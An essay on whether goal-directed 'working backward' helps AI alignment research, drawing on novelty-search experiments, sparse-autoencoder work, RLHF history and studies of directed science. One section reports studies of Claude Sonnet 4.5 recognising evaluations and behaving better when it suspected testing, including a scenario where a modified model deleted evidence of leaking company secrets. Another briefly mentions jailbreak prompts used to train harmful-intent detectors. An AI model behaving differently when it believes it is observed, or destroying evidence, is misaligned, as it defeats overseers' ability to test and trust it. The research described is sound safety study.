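Working backward saves time because it gives you a reason to drop ideas. Critics think it leads people to drop too many ideas too early, for three reasons. People can reject an idea after a quick test of usefulness, before anyone has developed it enough to judge. The steps that lead to a goal may look nothing like the goal, so people may reject them even after a careful test. And people with a mistaken picture of the problem can rule out a whole class of ideas, however long they spend on each one.

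### Dropping ideas within seconds

Some readers of Benson-Tilsen's dialogue on playful thinking said that they drop ideas too quickly. One disliked the dialogue at first, then reread it a year or two later and recognised a habit of their own, which they called the "tyranny of whys". Whenever a curious or unexpected idea comes to mind, this reader almost instantly asks whether it helps with their goal, and almost no ideas pass. The reader trims and twists the few that do until they sound useful, and those ideas then start to feel like obligations. Caring a lot about a goal is enough to produce this habit, even without pressure from anyone else.

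Another reader thought their best ideas had come in periods when they felt unusually little guilt or obligation about having an impact. If you habitually ask, seconds after having an idea, whether it will have an impact, the answer is nearly always "probably not", so you never explore related ideas. But useful ideas also start out unpromising and full of problems, and someone obsessed with impact finds it too unpleasant to spend hours on such ideas with nothing to show for it.

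A third reader said that after learning of GPT-3, they spent about six months following whatever was fun. They later spent two years mostly on "duty", which they thought had damaged their productivity and judgement.

These are people's memories of their own best periods, and other things could explain them. The second reader may have felt less guilty because the work was going well. The third had their playful period soon after GPT-3 came out, when, as Perez found, easy questions were plentiful. Still, it makes sense that a test of usefulness works badly on an idea that is ten seconds old, because there is so little to test. One machine-learning researcher reports learning from experience that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work, which is a reason to filter ideas. But the same researcher also learned that a good idea can take many tries before it works, so an early filter is likely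 to reject some good ideas.

### What an early filter is worth

Suppose a research group has 100 ideas, five of which would prove useful if developed. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each useful idea is worth 50 weeks of work. The group can develop every idea, or it can first ask how each one would reduce the risk from AI. Asking takes no time and eliminates 90 percent of the useless ideas, but it also eliminates some useful ones. The table shows, in weeks, the value of the useful ideas the group finds minus the time it spends.

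| Time to develop one idea | No filter | Filter that rejects 20% of useful ideas | Filter that rejects 80% of useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 230 | 197 | 48 |
| Two weeks | 50 | 173 | 29 |
| Eight weeks | −550 | 92 | −34 |

If it takes only a day to develop an idea, the group should try everything, because even the better filter loses more than it saves. At eight weeks, trying everything is a disaster. In general, the filter beats having no filter when

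c × R > m × G × V

Here c is the time it takes to develop an idea and R is the number of ideas the filter rejects. On the other side, m is the share of useful ideas the filter rejects, G is the number of useful ideas and V is the value of each. The better filter is worth using if an idea takes more than about three working days to develop. For the worse one, the threshold is a little over two weeks.

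The readers' complaints are about ideas near the top of this table. They were applying a test with a high error rate to ideas they could have explored in an afternoon. Someone deciding whether to start a two-month project has usually had time to work out enough detail for the test to be more accurate. A time-box gives the group a short period to develop an early idea to that point before judging it.

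The table also assumes that the group has unlimited time. Suppose it can develop only ten ideas, at two weeks each. If it picks them at random, it will find half a useful idea on average. The worse filter raises that to about one, and the better filter to about three. So when a group has far more ideas than time, a filter that discards most of the useful ideas can still help, as long as it discards a larger share of the useless ones.

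But suppose the filter rejects 95 percent of useful ideas and still only 90 percent of useless ones. The group then finds about a quarter of a useful idea on average, and would do better to pick ideas at random. Judgement that bad is unlikely to arise by accident, but it could if useful ideas tend to look wrong.

### Steps that lead away from the goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem "deceptive" when the obvious way of getting closer to the goal keeps you from reaching it. It illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out, so you have to push them further in to escape.

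Lehman and Stanley study evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate solutions, make slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring ones, and repeat the process. Normally the score measures how close each candidate comes to the goal. They compare this with novelty search, which scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of the others so far.

In their main experiment, the algorithm had to evolve a small neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, but it couldn't see the whole maze. In the objective-driven version, its score was

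f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. A robot that drives into one of them gets a high score, so the next generation contains many of its descendants. A robot on the right route may still be further from the goal at that stage, so the algorithm tends to drop it.

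Novelty search considers only where each robot ends up. A robot that ends at point x gets the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest points at which other robots ended, and dist is the squared distance between two points. The other robots are those in the current population and those in an archive of earlier robots that ended somewhere unusual at the time. The first robot to get stuck in a dead end therefore scores well, but the fiftieth scores almost nothing. To keep scoring, later generations have to reach places where no robot has been. The algorithm checks whether any robot has reached the goal, so that the search can stop, but it gives no credit for getting closer.

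On the easier of two maps, both methods solved the maze in all 40 runs, but objective-driven search took about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000. On the harder map, objective-driven search succeeded in three of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Lehman and Stanley also tried giving the robots random scores, which worked in four runs, so scoring robots by their distance from the goal was no more helpful on this map than scoring them at random.

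They found a smaller difference with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. At first every robot falls over, so scoring them by distance rewards the ones that fall furthest, which doesn't lead to walking. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for objective-driven search.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less you can learn from apparent progress toward it. If that holds for research, it should worry people trying to prevent a catastrophe, because that is among the most ambitious objectives. Stanley and Lehman later applied the idea well beyond computing in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that setting an objective ruins your chance of reaching it. The 2011 paper is more careful, claiming only that there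 are other useful ways to guide a search and warning readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better".

### How far the maze resembles research

Novelty search depends on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder map, robots could count as new by wandering into the empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in five runs out of 100. Objective-driven search did no better, solving it in two.

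The walls help novelty search because they force a robot to learn to steer before it can get anywhere new. They do more than limit the number of possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley kept the walls but recorded each robot's position up to 200 times along the way, which gives vastly more ways to be different, novelty search did about as well as before. Research has some constraints like the walls, since a proof has to be valid and an experiment has to run. But you can write any number of papers that differ from all earlier ones without learning anything about AI risk, so in this respect research seems closer to the maze without walls.

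Each trial in the maze also takes very little time. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials to solve the harder map. If each trial were a two-week research project, that would be about 1,350 years of work for one person. The search has no deadline beyond a generous limit on the number of trials. A failed run uses only computer time, but alignment researchers can't start again if they spend the remaining years exploring in the wrong direction.

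I think the most important difference is that the algorithm has a test for success. It searches without using the goal but tests every robot against it, so a success can't go unnoticed. Nobody has a test like that for having solved alignment, so a curious researcher could find exactly what the field needs and move on without realising it.

Later experiments mostly confirm the original result, but they also show that novelty search can fail most of the time on a hard problem. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested several methods on four mazes. Objective-driven search never reached the goal in 100 runs of the most deceptive maze, and neither did random scoring. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), objective-driven search again failed every time on the hardest map, but novelty search reached the goal in only 14 of 50 runs. A newer method that also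 encourages robots to spread out reached it in 24.

The "no free lunch" theorem also gives a mathematical reason not to expect one method to work best on every problem. It shows that for certain types of problem, every search method performs equally well when averaged over all the problems of that type. A method can do better only by suiting the structure of the particular problem, and people disagree about the structure of alignment.

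The maze experiments also test something narrower than working backward. The objective-driven algorithm measures the straight-line distance to the goal and treats closer as better, without reasoning about how to get there. By contrast, someone solving Pólya's puzzle backward works out that they need one quart in order to get six, even though one quart isn't much like six. Similarly, with a map of the maze, you could trace the route back from the goal and discover that the robot has to begin by driving away from it.

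So the experiments are stronger evidence against judging projects by whether they look like alignment or improve a score than against reasoning backward through the steps. This criticism applies more to Google DeepMind's proxy tasks than to Carlsmith's map of intermediate goals. But to trace a route back through a maze, you need to know where the walls are. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that training a system on a carefully chosen series of easier tasks can get around deception. They say this takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and that for ambitious goals it may be impossible to identify the right steps beforehand. If alignment is like that, someone who reasons backward will get stuck or start guessing, and may then fall back on whatever looks closest to the goal.

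### A mistaken picture of the problem

You can also lose good ideas by sorting them into the wrong categories. Lehman and Stanley tried a version of novelty search that described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from it, so a robot somewhere new could be overlooked because another had reached a familiar dead end at the same distance. On the harder map, this version succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 for the original.

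Having less information did not cause the damage. Another version of the experiment divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored where in its square a robot ended. Novelty search still found the goal reliably, though it took about three times as many trials. The squares grouped robots that ended near each other, while distance from the goal grouped robots that had little in common.

Alignment researchers group ideas too. Orthogonal's mathematical plan, for example, lets it set aside questions such as what goals GPT-4 has. This saves a lot of time if Orthogonal is right about how AI will go wrong, but if the dangerous systems turn out to resemble GPT-4, one mistaken assumption will have led it to set aside many of the questions that matter.

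This problem is harder to fix than a hasty test. You can give a half-formed idea another two weeks and then ask again whether it helps, but if you judge the result by the same mistaken story, you will probably reject it again. Fixing the problem requires testing the story itself, or listening to people who believe a different one. In the filter example, the errors would be concentrated on one kind of useful idea, which may be the only kind that would have worked, rather than scattered at random among all of them.

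### How defenders can reply

One reply is that people who don't work backward also narrow their search, usually without noticing. Even novelty search does this, because someone has to decide what counts as a new behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley say that this choice introduces its own bias. In research, what counts as new depends partly on reviewers, and what seems worth exploring depends on taste. In Wentworth's streetlight argument, Bob narrowed his search without any theory of impact.

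One reader's response to Benson-Tilsen supports this reply. The reader had been intensely curious from ages 11 to 14, then lost much of that curiosity. They blamed the feeling that all their learning had to serve particular goals. But they also blamed wanting achievements they could talk about, which led them to work through a checklist of maths topics instead of exploring the maths they wanted to think about. They avoided puzzles they expected to fail at, too. Someone could give up backward chaining and still have those other habits.

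Defenders can also point out that people can revise their chains of reasoning. The algorithm in the maze will keep favouring the same dead end for 200,000 trials, but a person would notice that the score had stopped rising and ask why. *What's my goal?* recommends asking its title question at the start of a project and whenever you have a nagging feeling. Sometimes the answer is that you need to find out what you are doing, and the best way is to play around without worrying about goals. In that case, you have reasoned your way to undirected exploration and know why you are doing it.

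This works well if you can tell that the chain is wrong. In the maze, the robots in the dead end score better than those on the right route, so the only sign of trouble is that they stop making progress. An alignment project in a dead end may not show even that sign, because it can keep producing papers.

Someone unsure which chain is right can keep several. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) applies this idea to deceptive problems by splitting one objective into many. In its maze, each region has its own score, so a robot that does well in an unpromising region can still earn credit, even if robots elsewhere end closer to the goal. Similarly, a researcher could keep an idea if it would help under any one of three accounts of how AI goes wrong. That would protect against relying on a single mistaken account, provided the three are really different. It isn't guaranteed to help, since Lehman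 and Stanley note that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder.

A search can also use novelty and usefulness as separate criteria. In one replication of the maze experiment that Lehman and Stanley describe, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) instead combines novelty search with a person who picks out promising steps. A mentor does roughly the same when they let a student explore and then suggest which results to pursue.

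A researcher who divides a week between three chains may not get far on any of them. A field can pursue several chains more easily, because different people can hold different views and work on them full time. Stanley has said in talks that it is in your interest for others not to follow the path you think is right, because they may lay the stepping stones for your greatest discoveries. On this view, you could work backward yourself and still want some of your colleagues not to.

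## What past alignment projects show about predicting impact

Lehman and Stanley could send robots through the same maze many times, but alignment researchers can run each project only once. You can still compare what researchers expected from a project with what happened. They have written fairly frank accounts of sparse autoencoders, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

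### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually means little to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a dictionary that can have more than 100,000 of them. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild the original numbers accurately while using few latents at a time, and they hope each latent will stand for a concept people can recognise.

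The theory of impact was that if SAEs found the concepts a model really uses, researchers could read any part of its activity, which would make almost everything else in interpretability easier, such as checking for deception. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on the technique. For the first half of the year, it mainly tried to make SAEs rebuild the model's activity more accurately with the same number of latents, and Nanda later said he didn't think he had learned much in that time. Nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be or what a slightly better one could be used for.

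A later experiment suggests that this score could have kept improving without bringing the team much closer to its goal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four leading designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

The team then tried a different approach. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with the ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts disguised in ways that weren't in the detector's training data. The obvious alternative was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's activity. The researchers expected the probe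 to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a detector that used only a few recognisable concepts would avoid this and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The training prompts used four jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into helping with a harmful request), and the unfamiliar prompts used two others. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

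On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999, which means that it would almost always rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector using a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 latents could, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

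Another comparison suggested that this happened because the SAE threw away information the detector needed. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt version of the model's activity instead of the original, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in a way the researchers hadn't planned, by exposing a flaw in the data. One latent was very good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, but this also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

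But you may not need an SAE to find such flaws. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but were repeatedly fooled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's report, so the two aren't fully independent.

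Smith and colleagues found their result disheartening but said it alone wouldn't have made them change direction. SAEs had also done poorly in other groups' attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. The team therefore lowered the priority of basic SAE research. It kept SAEs as a tool but suspected the field had invested too much in them.

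The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an SAE that completely broke a model's activity into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because a detector that relies on a few sensible concepts may not work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are now much more confused about whether even the best possible SAE should have won. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so losing to a simple probe counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

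Marks asks whether SAEs find a model's concepts, while Nanda asks whether they are worth the effort. The experiment is much better evidence on Nanda's question than on Marks's.

I think the slow start was mostly because the theory of impact went untested for so long. It led the team to a reasonable technique, but for months nobody derived a prediction from it that could fail. When the researchers did, the prediction was wrong, and it wasn't clear that the theory had implied it. Stating a theory as a chain of steps makes such tests easier to think of, but they may still test the wrong step.

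The results have led some researchers to a more modest theory. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), argue that SAEs are less effective for acting on known concepts but especially good for discovering unknown ones. Nanda reached much the same view. Marks, however, thinks only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in overseeing how a model thinks when no data isolates the thinking you want to stop. These researchers broadly agree about what SAEs can do today but disagree about which theory of impact should guide work on them.

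### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Companies test models in invented situations where a model would gain by behaving badly, and Nanda describes a model that recognised these tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at noticing tests. Researchers suppressed this awareness with a very simple intervention, and the tests detected misalignment again. In the version Nanda's team published, the measured rate was roughly 8 percent.

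Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows that the 0 percent comes from one set of 100 invented scenarios. In more than 80 percent of cases, the model said it might be in a test. Anthropic had also trained it on very similar scenarios, so it had in effect practised. On a much broader automated audit, misaligned behaviour fell by more than half compared with Claude Sonnet 4, but not to zero.

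To see how much the awareness mattered, the researchers picked 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE latents. The other four each came from comparing the model's activity on two short prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and one describing it as real. Suppressing any of these patterns made the model mention tests less often. Misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 percent at most, and the rate was between 0 and 5 percent for most of the patterns. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents produced no misaligned actions, so the effect probably wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

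The 8 percent is therefore the high end of 14 attempts, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misalignment. Even for a single attempt, 8 cases out of 100 would be compatible with a rate from about 4 to 15 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios without any intervention. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the interventions raised the newer model's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crimes, the newer model's rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the newer model improved partly, but not entirely, because it noticed it was being tested.

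One scenario shows why even that is hard to establish. The model played an assistant that had been leaking a company's techniques to students and got a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refused, without mentioning that it might be in a test. With one pattern suppressed, it deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken awareness of being tested had influenced the model. But the altered model also didn't reason about the deletion at all, which was unusual, so the intervention may just have made it worse at reasoning.

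Nanda takes the case as a lesson about simple methods, saying that the ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models were basically useless here, while subtracting the difference between the model's activity on two prompts worked. Anthropic's account gives SAEs a larger role. The researchers used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final version, and found that latents for fake or suspicious content had become more active on the tests. In a separate set of audits, suppressing either one SAE latent or the difference in activity between one pair of prompts increased several kinds of worrying behaviour.

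The SAE helped show the researchers where to look, but the simple comparison was about as useful as the SAE for acting on what they found. This fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw. However, the researchers could also see from transcripts that the model was talking about tests increasingly often during training, so they might well have investigated without the SAE.

Anthropic looked inside the model because future models might develop subtle misalignment that behavioural tests would miss. This reasoning was a good guide, since the work did expose a weakness in those tests, but it was vague enough that the findings could still surprise the researchers. They made evaluation awareness their main focus after seeing it grow during training, and they found no sign of the strategic deception that people usually worry about. They suspect that recognising a test mostly reminds the model of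 its ethical principles.

The value of the intervention also looked different a few weeks later, with Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, by a researcher who had worked on a similar project outside Anthropic, reports that Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios like those in its tests. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in the new model, the model mentioned tests less, but its misalignment rate hardly changed. Hua guesses that this model's good behavior depended less on thinking it was being tested. Alternatively, the intervention may have mostly stopped the model from mentioning its suspicions without removing them.

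Models still sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. You could judge the original project a success because it exposed a lasting problem, or a smaller success because researchers soon learned less from its particular intervention.

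### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has had far larger effects than either of these projects, and people still disagree about whether those effects were good. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains why he did this work and why he still thinks it was worthwhile.

His theory of impact dates from about 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions and train it to take the ones they judged best. He expected problems with this, because people can't always tell whether an action is good and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted researchers to work on fixes, such as debate. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgements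 was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong with it later. He thought they might become interested if he could make the basic version work.

Christiano originally considered using an algorithm in place of the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive. The first project went surprisingly well. Language models were harder. Christiano's mid-2017 prototype, which used an older type of network, didn't look promising enough to expand. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish one in the first half of 2018, and says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

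The failed prototype shows the risk of abandoning an idea after one quick test. Its result was probably accurate for the networks of 2017, but someone who had dropped the whole idea because of it would have missed what became a standard way to train language models.

Much of the plan then worked. RLHF proved practical, researchers could study its failures on real systems, and Christiano says that debate and related proposals build directly on it. He thinks it is hard to persuade people to work on the problems RLHF can't fix until someone has built it and fixed the ones it can. He also accepts that if training on human judgements can't work for advanced systems, most of these benefits aren't real. The theory of impact therefore predicted the next few steps well, but nobody yet knows whether the last step, applying the approach to advanced systems, will work.

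The critics are mostly concerned with a side effect outside this chain. RLHF made language models more useful, which may have brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments, one critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and the critic guessed that this had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also recalled arguing for two years beforehand that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, while Christiano thought a large effect was unlikely. If this recollection is accurate, at least one person foresaw the side effect.

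Christiano disagrees with the critic about what caused ChatGPT's success. He points out that it was easy to use, that it was trained to hold a conversation, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thinks a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have caught on by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He also objects to how the critic assigns credit. You could tell an equally dramatic story about the founding of OpenAI, Microsoft's investment or Google's early caution, and if each gets credit for billions of dollars, the total will be far more than anyone invested.

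His own wild guess is that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two estimates are so far apart because each depends on a guess about what OpenAI would have released in 2022 without RLHF and how the world would have reacted.

Christiano also thinks someone else would have built RLHF. A reinforcement learning specialist led the team behind ChatGPT, and Christiano expects that the specialist would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway. If people hadn't adopted RLHF, Christiano thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

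This defence lowers the estimated benefit as well as the estimated harm. If someone else would have built RLHF a year later, Christiano's team gave companies a year of better products and gave safety researchers a year to study its failures. The work was then good on balance only if the researchers' year was worth more. The critic noticed that people who defended RLHF before ChatGPT often said it might not happen without them, so they could hardly excuse it as inevitable. Christiano's position is more consistent, because he says he always expected someone to build it eventually and thought building it sooner was valuable.

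He doesn't count all RLHF work as alignment research. He thinks each new project needs its own argument that it helps with an important failure, such as people being unable to judge a model's answers. That standard is sensible, but his original project would have met it easily, and people still disagree about whether that project did more harm than good.

### How much to trust these stories

The people who told these stories had reasons for choosing them. Nanda used SAEs and evaluation awareness to explain why his team had changed direction, and both examples illustrate his view well. Christiano was defending his own work. Someone recommending patient, ambitious research would have picked other examples, perhaps including a technique that looked useless for three years and then worked.

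All three projects had at least a rough theory of impact from the start, so they don't show how often researchers find something important while following an idle question. They also came from large AI companies, which could risk spending a year on a technique that disappointed them. A student who can choose only one project may reasonably want better odds of success.

It would take a very large collection of cases to settle whether working backward leads to more useful projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of projects chosen by working backward turn out to be useful, compared with 20 percent of those chosen some other way. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, you would need to follow about 290 projects of each kind and agree on which ones were useful. You would also need to assign researchers to each method at random, because people who like to work backward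 may differ from those who don't in talent, funding or choice of topic.

Nobody can yet say whether SAEs, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or RLHF will have changed the chance of a catastrophe, which is the outcome that matters. But we can check nearer predictions. Smith and colleagues wrongly expected SAE detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts. Christiano correctly expected RLHF to be practical, though it took longer than he had planned. Researchers could learn more from their own record if they wrote down several such predictions at the start of each project, with probabilities, and scored them at the end. The scores would show how well they predict the early steps from a project to its impact. They might still be badly wrong about the later steps, as the argument over ChatGPT shows, because those depend on what companies and the public do with the result.

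## What the history of science shows about directed research

Alignment research is too young to have produced the hundreds of cases that a fair comparison would need, but other fields have longer records. Since the 1960s, several groups have traced inventions or treatments in actual use back to the research behind them, to find out how much of that research had a practical purpose at the time. Their answers range from nearly all of it to less than a third, largely because they looked back over different periods and meant different things by "practical".

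### Twenty weapon systems

In 1965, the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it was getting for its research money. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of technical specialists examined 20 recent pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo plane and a navigation satellite. They generally compared each one with the older system that did the same job, identified what was new, and used documents and interviews to trace each new idea to the person who first had it. They called the idea, together with the work of testing it, an "Event". They documented 710 Events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

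The teams classified 91 percent of the events as research in technology, such as developing a new material or showing that a device could work, and only 9 percent as research in science. They also divided basic science into directed research, where a scientist starts with a problem somebody has stated and reports back to that person, and undirected research, where a scientist starts with something they have observed and reports to other scientists. A 1967 summary of the project in the journal *Science* attributed only 0.3 percent of the events, or about two of the 710, to undirected science.

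Most of the useful work also had a definite purpose. In 61 percent of events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. More than 85 percent of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned readers not to treat this as a judgement on basic science, though it looks like strong support for starting with the weapon and working backward. He doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller, more rugged amplifier if they knew nothing about wave mechanics or how electrons behave in solids.

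### A longer look back

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of research with no particular application in mind, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). It sorts the events behind them into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70 percent were nonmission research.

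Both results could be accurate, because the two studies looked back over different periods. Isenson's Hindsight teams generally stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. Most of the systems they studied date from the late 1950s and early 1960s, so they were usually looking back 10 to 20 years. The histories in TRACES go back as far as the 1850s, and nonmission research is most common in them 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The Hindsight teams therefore mostly stopped just short of the period in which TRACES found the most nonmission research.

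The history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through work on telephones, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with the most activity in the 1930s. The first commercial use in computers came in the early 1950s. If you ignored everything before 1945, you would miss the first 50 years, including the most important decade, and would probably conclude that engineers did nearly all the work.

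The cut-off also limits the delays Hindsight could find. Directed science typically took about nine years to get into a weapon, while some undirected science took 20 years or more. But a team that looks back at most 25 years can't discover a delay of 40 years, so the true gap between the two may be larger.

Comparing each weapon with its predecessor excluded still more of the basic science from the count. An old missile and its replacement both depend on Newton's laws, so those laws didn't count as an improvement. Isenson acknowledged that uses of Newton's, Maxwell's or Ohm's laws in these systems would far outnumber the recent events if they were all counted. He thought undirected research had been of immense value over 50 years or more.

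The definitions also mattered. TRACES treats research as mission-oriented if it was done for a specific application. Suppose a scientist works on the theory of picking a signal out of noise because she knows radar engineers are struggling with it, but not for any particular radar. Her work is nonmission under a strict reading of that definition. Isenson could have called it directed, because it addresses the engineers' problem.

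There was plenty of research like hers. Isenson considered four groups of scientific events most important because so many systems relied on them: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. In each group, most of the research was independent of any specific weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding the design engineers back. The same facts would justify putting these events in either column.

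Each study also reached a conclusion that suited the agency that paid for it. The Defense Department wanted to manage weapons research efficiently and found that purposeful research was productive. When the National Science Foundation asked whether nonmission research mattered, it found that it did. Neither agency had to cheat, because each could get an answer it liked by asking the question in the way that came naturally to it.

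### Counting the failures as well

In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that about 40 percent of the research articles essential to later clinical advances were not clinically oriented when scientists did the work. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* recounts that Grant and colleagues later repeated the study with a revised method and found that only 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Their own estimate covers a tenfold range, though, so it doesn't settle how much clinical advances depend on basic research either.

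Even if these studies were done perfectly, they wouldn't show which kind of research to do, because they all start from successes. Suppose a funder supports 900 directed projects and 100 undirected ones, and a tenth of each kind turns out to be useful. A historian who traced the useful results would find 90 directed projects and 10 undirected ones. Both kinds are equally likely to succeed, but someone who saw only the successes could easily conclude that directed research works nine times as well.

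Hindsight comes close to making this mistake. It suggests as one possible conclusion that a funder who only wants knowledge for weapons should spend about a tenth as much on science as on technology. But if the department was already spending in roughly that proportion, the counts would show only that both kinds of research were equally productive per dollar.

Isenson did compare results with spending in one place. During the years when nearly all the events occurred, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The other spending was nearly 40 percent of the total but produced only 5 percent of the useful knowledge. Per dollar, the department's research was about 11 times as likely to end up in a weapon. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since people seldom improve weapons without trying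 to, and military engineers were more likely to hear about military research. Still, it is a reason to doubt that researchers working on something else will happen to solve your problem within 20 years.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) avoid the problem by starting with the grants. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, they followed 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2007. Only about 8 percent led directly to a patent, but 31 percent produced an article that a company's patent cited. Fewer than 1 percent led directly to a patent on an approved drug, and 5 percent produced an article cited by such a patent. Most of the practical value they could measure therefore came from inventions by people other than the grant holders.

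The researchers then compared basic and applied grants. Because "basic" has no agreed definition, they tried four, including whether the grant's abstract mentioned a disease. Companies' patents cited research from 35 percent of the disease-oriented grants and 30 percent of the others. The gap was even smaller between research on patients and other research, and between projects the funder requested and projects scientists proposed themselves. Among grants that didn't mention a disease, work on simple organisms was almost as likely to lead to a patent as work on animals closer to humans.

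Measured by approved drugs, the grants that didn't mention a disease did about as well as those that mentioned one. They seemed to take longer to produce results, but they also kept producing them for longer.

Li and colleagues found little evidence that basic grants did much better or much worse than applied ones, which counts against both the view that curiosity-driven research wastes public money and the view that it is the main source of breakthroughs. They may have underestimated basic research, because they didn't count a grant if its articles influenced a patent only through other articles that the patent cited. A patent citation is also a weak sign of usefulness, since applicants cite articles partly to satisfy the law.

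### Wanting both understanding and use

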